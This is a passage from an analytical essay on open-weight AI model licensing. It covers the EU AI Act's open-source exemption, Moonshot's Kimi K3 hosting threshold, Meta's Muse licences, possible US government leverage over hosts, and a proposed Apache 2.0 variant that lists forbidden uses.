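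An open-source licence can reduce a developer's legal duties in the EU. Since 2 August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models. Chae and colleagues explain that Article 53(2) lifts this duty for models under a free and open-source licence, as long as the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers still have some other duties, including publishing a summary of the training data.

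The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to choose permissive licences only for smaller models. Meta happens to fit this pattern, as it released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and wrote its own licence for the much larger Muse Spark Open.

TechCentral.ie presents Meta's strategy as aligned with the Act, but this doesn't show that the Act caused it. Meta also had commercial reasons to treat the larger model differently. The exemption is less useful than it seems, because a developer can often meet its conditions with a good model card, which already contains much of the same information. The main benefit may be less exposure to a regulator that can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. That could matter to Meta, which refused to sign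 the EU's code of practice for these models.

If regulators read "free and open-source" as strictly as the Open Source Initiative does, a developer that forbids the use of its model for weapons would have to provide more documentation than one that sets no restrictions. Deployers of the unrestricted model could then receive neither a list of forbidden uses nor the documentation the Act would otherwise require. Regulators could fix this by allowing a few narrow safety restrictions under the exemption.

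### Kimi K3 and the price of hosting

While Google and Meta were adopting Apache 2.0, Moonshot moved the other way. Its modified MIT licence for Kimi K2 had added only a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K3 licence of 27 July 2026 is no longer called a modified MIT licence, and that Moonshot consistently describes the model as "open weight", not open source.

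The new clause concerns hosting companies, which give other people access to a language model, for example through an API, in a way that lets those people control its inputs, parameters or training data. The licence calls this business "Model as a Service". A hosting company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The table applies the published licence to some hypothetical users.

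| User of Kimi K3 | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| The scam-advice charity, in its own chatbot | Obey the law and keep the notices on any copies |
| The electric company, for internal planning | The same |
| An app with $30 million in monthly revenue, on its own servers | Also display "Kimi K3" in the app |
| The same app, through a hosting company that Moonshot has certified | No need to display the name |
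| A hosting company with $50 million in annual revenue | Sign an agreement before any commercial use |
| A service that only forwards requests to other hosts | No agreement |

The exemption in the fourth row would have helped to settle whether Cursor had to credit Kimi K2.5.

The hosting clause's $20 million threshold counts all of a group's revenue, so a telecoms company with a tiny hosting business would exceed it. Once a hosting company exceeds the threshold, the licence requires an agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose". On a literal reading, a large cloud company that never rented out K3 but used it in a customer-service product would also need Moonshot's permission.

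Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. K3's size makes the clause harder to avoid. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, too large for the two Mac Studios that can run Muse Spark Open. Most people who want K3 will have to rent it from Moonshot or from a company that has signed a contract.

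Interconnected suggests that Moonshot wants a share of the money hosts make from its work. Moonshot also needs the hosts, because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone and had to stop accepting new customers after the launch. Hosts seem to have accepted the arrangement quickly. Willison found K3 on OpenRouter from seven providers on the day the weights came out, mostly at Moonshot's own prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

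### Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open

Meta adopted a similar threshold on 15 October 2026. Meta said in its announcement that the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that allow many developers to use Muse Spark Open for free. Financial Express reports that a business that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $20 million in the previous 12 months must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before it offers the model through an API or as a hosted service. Developers may use the model to train smaller ones.

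This is a big change from Llama's threshold of 700 million monthly users, because it affects most established hosting companies. An ordinary company running the model for its own staff should notice little difference.

The thresholds determine which hosts must pay Moonshot or Meta, but they don't restrict what the models are used for. A host above either threshold can pay and serve the same fraudster as a smaller host that owes nothing. Meta separately included an acceptable-use policy, as it did with Llama, while Moonshot's licence only requires people to follow applicable laws.

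The usual reasons for leaving out use restrictions don't apply to Moonshot. The company had already written its own licence and given up the open-source label, and lawyers already had to read the new terms. A ban on weapons work would have added little to these burdens. Moonshot evidently thought a payment clause was worth the trouble but a list of forbidden uses was not. This fits Henderson and Lemley's expectation that companies will enforce terms that protect their business long before terms that protect the public.

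Moonshot can also enforce the payment clause more easily than a ban, because hosts have to advertise K3 to find customers.

### How a commercial contract could help regulators

The hosting agreements may make Moonshot's models easier for the US government to restrict, which Moonshot did not want. Interconnected explains that American officials have debated ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, but their legal powers mostly cover business dealings. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of information, which the government couldn't prohibit with those powers.

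A signed contract between Moonshot and an American host looks much more like a business dealing than hosting under the K2 licence, which required no deal with Moonshot. A Commerce Department rule lets the agency block information technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it sees a national security risk. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, after which American companies could not lawfully keep such a contract.

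These powers would apply based on who made the model, not how people use it, and would reach only hosting companies, so anyone with enough hardware could keep running a copy. But they show that when a developer charges companies to host its model, it creates a short list of identifiable companies, which a government could use if it wanted hosts to filter requests or check customers' identities. Releasing a model under Apache 2.0 creates no such list, because the developer has no reason to know who hosts it.

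### Which protections disappear with the use restrictions?

Dropping a list of forbidden uses changes little for criminals, who ignored it anyway. It also changes little for people who remove models' refusals, since they modify Llama, which has such a list, about as often as Qwen.

Meta loses the most oversight over careful companies whose plans are lawful but risky. Electric companies that wanted to use Llama on the grid had to ask Meta first, as did defence contractors. With Muse Glimmer they don't have to ask, so Meta won't learn what they are doing. Meta has also lost the ability to object on the basis of its licence. In 2024 it could call the Chinese military's work with Llama unauthorised, but Muse Glimmer's licence would allow the same researchers to adapt the model.

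Users of the finished products also lose some protection. Llama's policy requires deployers to tell people about known dangers of their systems, and Apache 2.0 does not. Consumer law in many countries requires some warnings anyway, but a chatbot's maker would no longer breach its licence by leaving them out. Deployers would no longer face the pressure of Llama's indemnity either, although they can still be sued directly if their chatbot hurts someone.

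A model's origin may also become harder to trace. The Hugging Face user arpecious published *Optime 30B* with Meta's Muse Glimmer card still attached, so readers can tell what the model is. If it had been built on Llama, its name would have had to begin with "Llama". Apache 2.0 requires people to keep notices but lets them choose any name, and a later copy without the card would give a deployer little sign that Meta's safety advice applied to it.

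Researchers gain from the change. A university team, for example, can now remove the refusals from Muse Glimmer to see how well they were built, publish the results and share the altered model without breaching Meta's terms.

Other protections, such as Muse Glimmer's safety tuning, never depended on the licence. Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety information in a model card depended mostly on which company wrote it and almost not at all on the model's popularity. A developer can therefore document its model well or badly whether or not it restricts use.

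### A version of Apache with forbidden uses

Chae and colleagues think developers should not have to choose between a familiar licence and a binding policy. They propose a revised Apache 2.0 for models, with a list of forbidden uses attached as an exhibit and a clause that lets the developer end the licence after a serious breach. Anyone who passed the model on would have to include the licence, and therefore the list. This is better than Llama's arrangement, in which recipients have to follow a link to find the forbidden uses.

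The draft keeps Apache's grant of "irrevocable" rights but adds a power to terminate them, which could lead to disputes over which clause prevails. It also adopts the Llama 4 policy unchanged as its list of forbidden uses. If many developers used the draft, Meta's doubtful ban on running power grids would apply to their models too, and the electric company would have fewer alternatives.

A developer that adopted the draft would also give up the benefits that made Apache attractive. The Open Source Initiative could not approve a licence with a list of forbidden uses, lawyers would have to study the new text, and the developer might lose the EU exemption. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement would remain difficult and do not rely on the courts alone. They suggest that repositories make people acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, let users report obvious misuse,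 and remove models repeatedly linked to it. Hugging Face could do all of this for a model under the ordinary Apache licence, since a repository can set its own rules for what it hosts.
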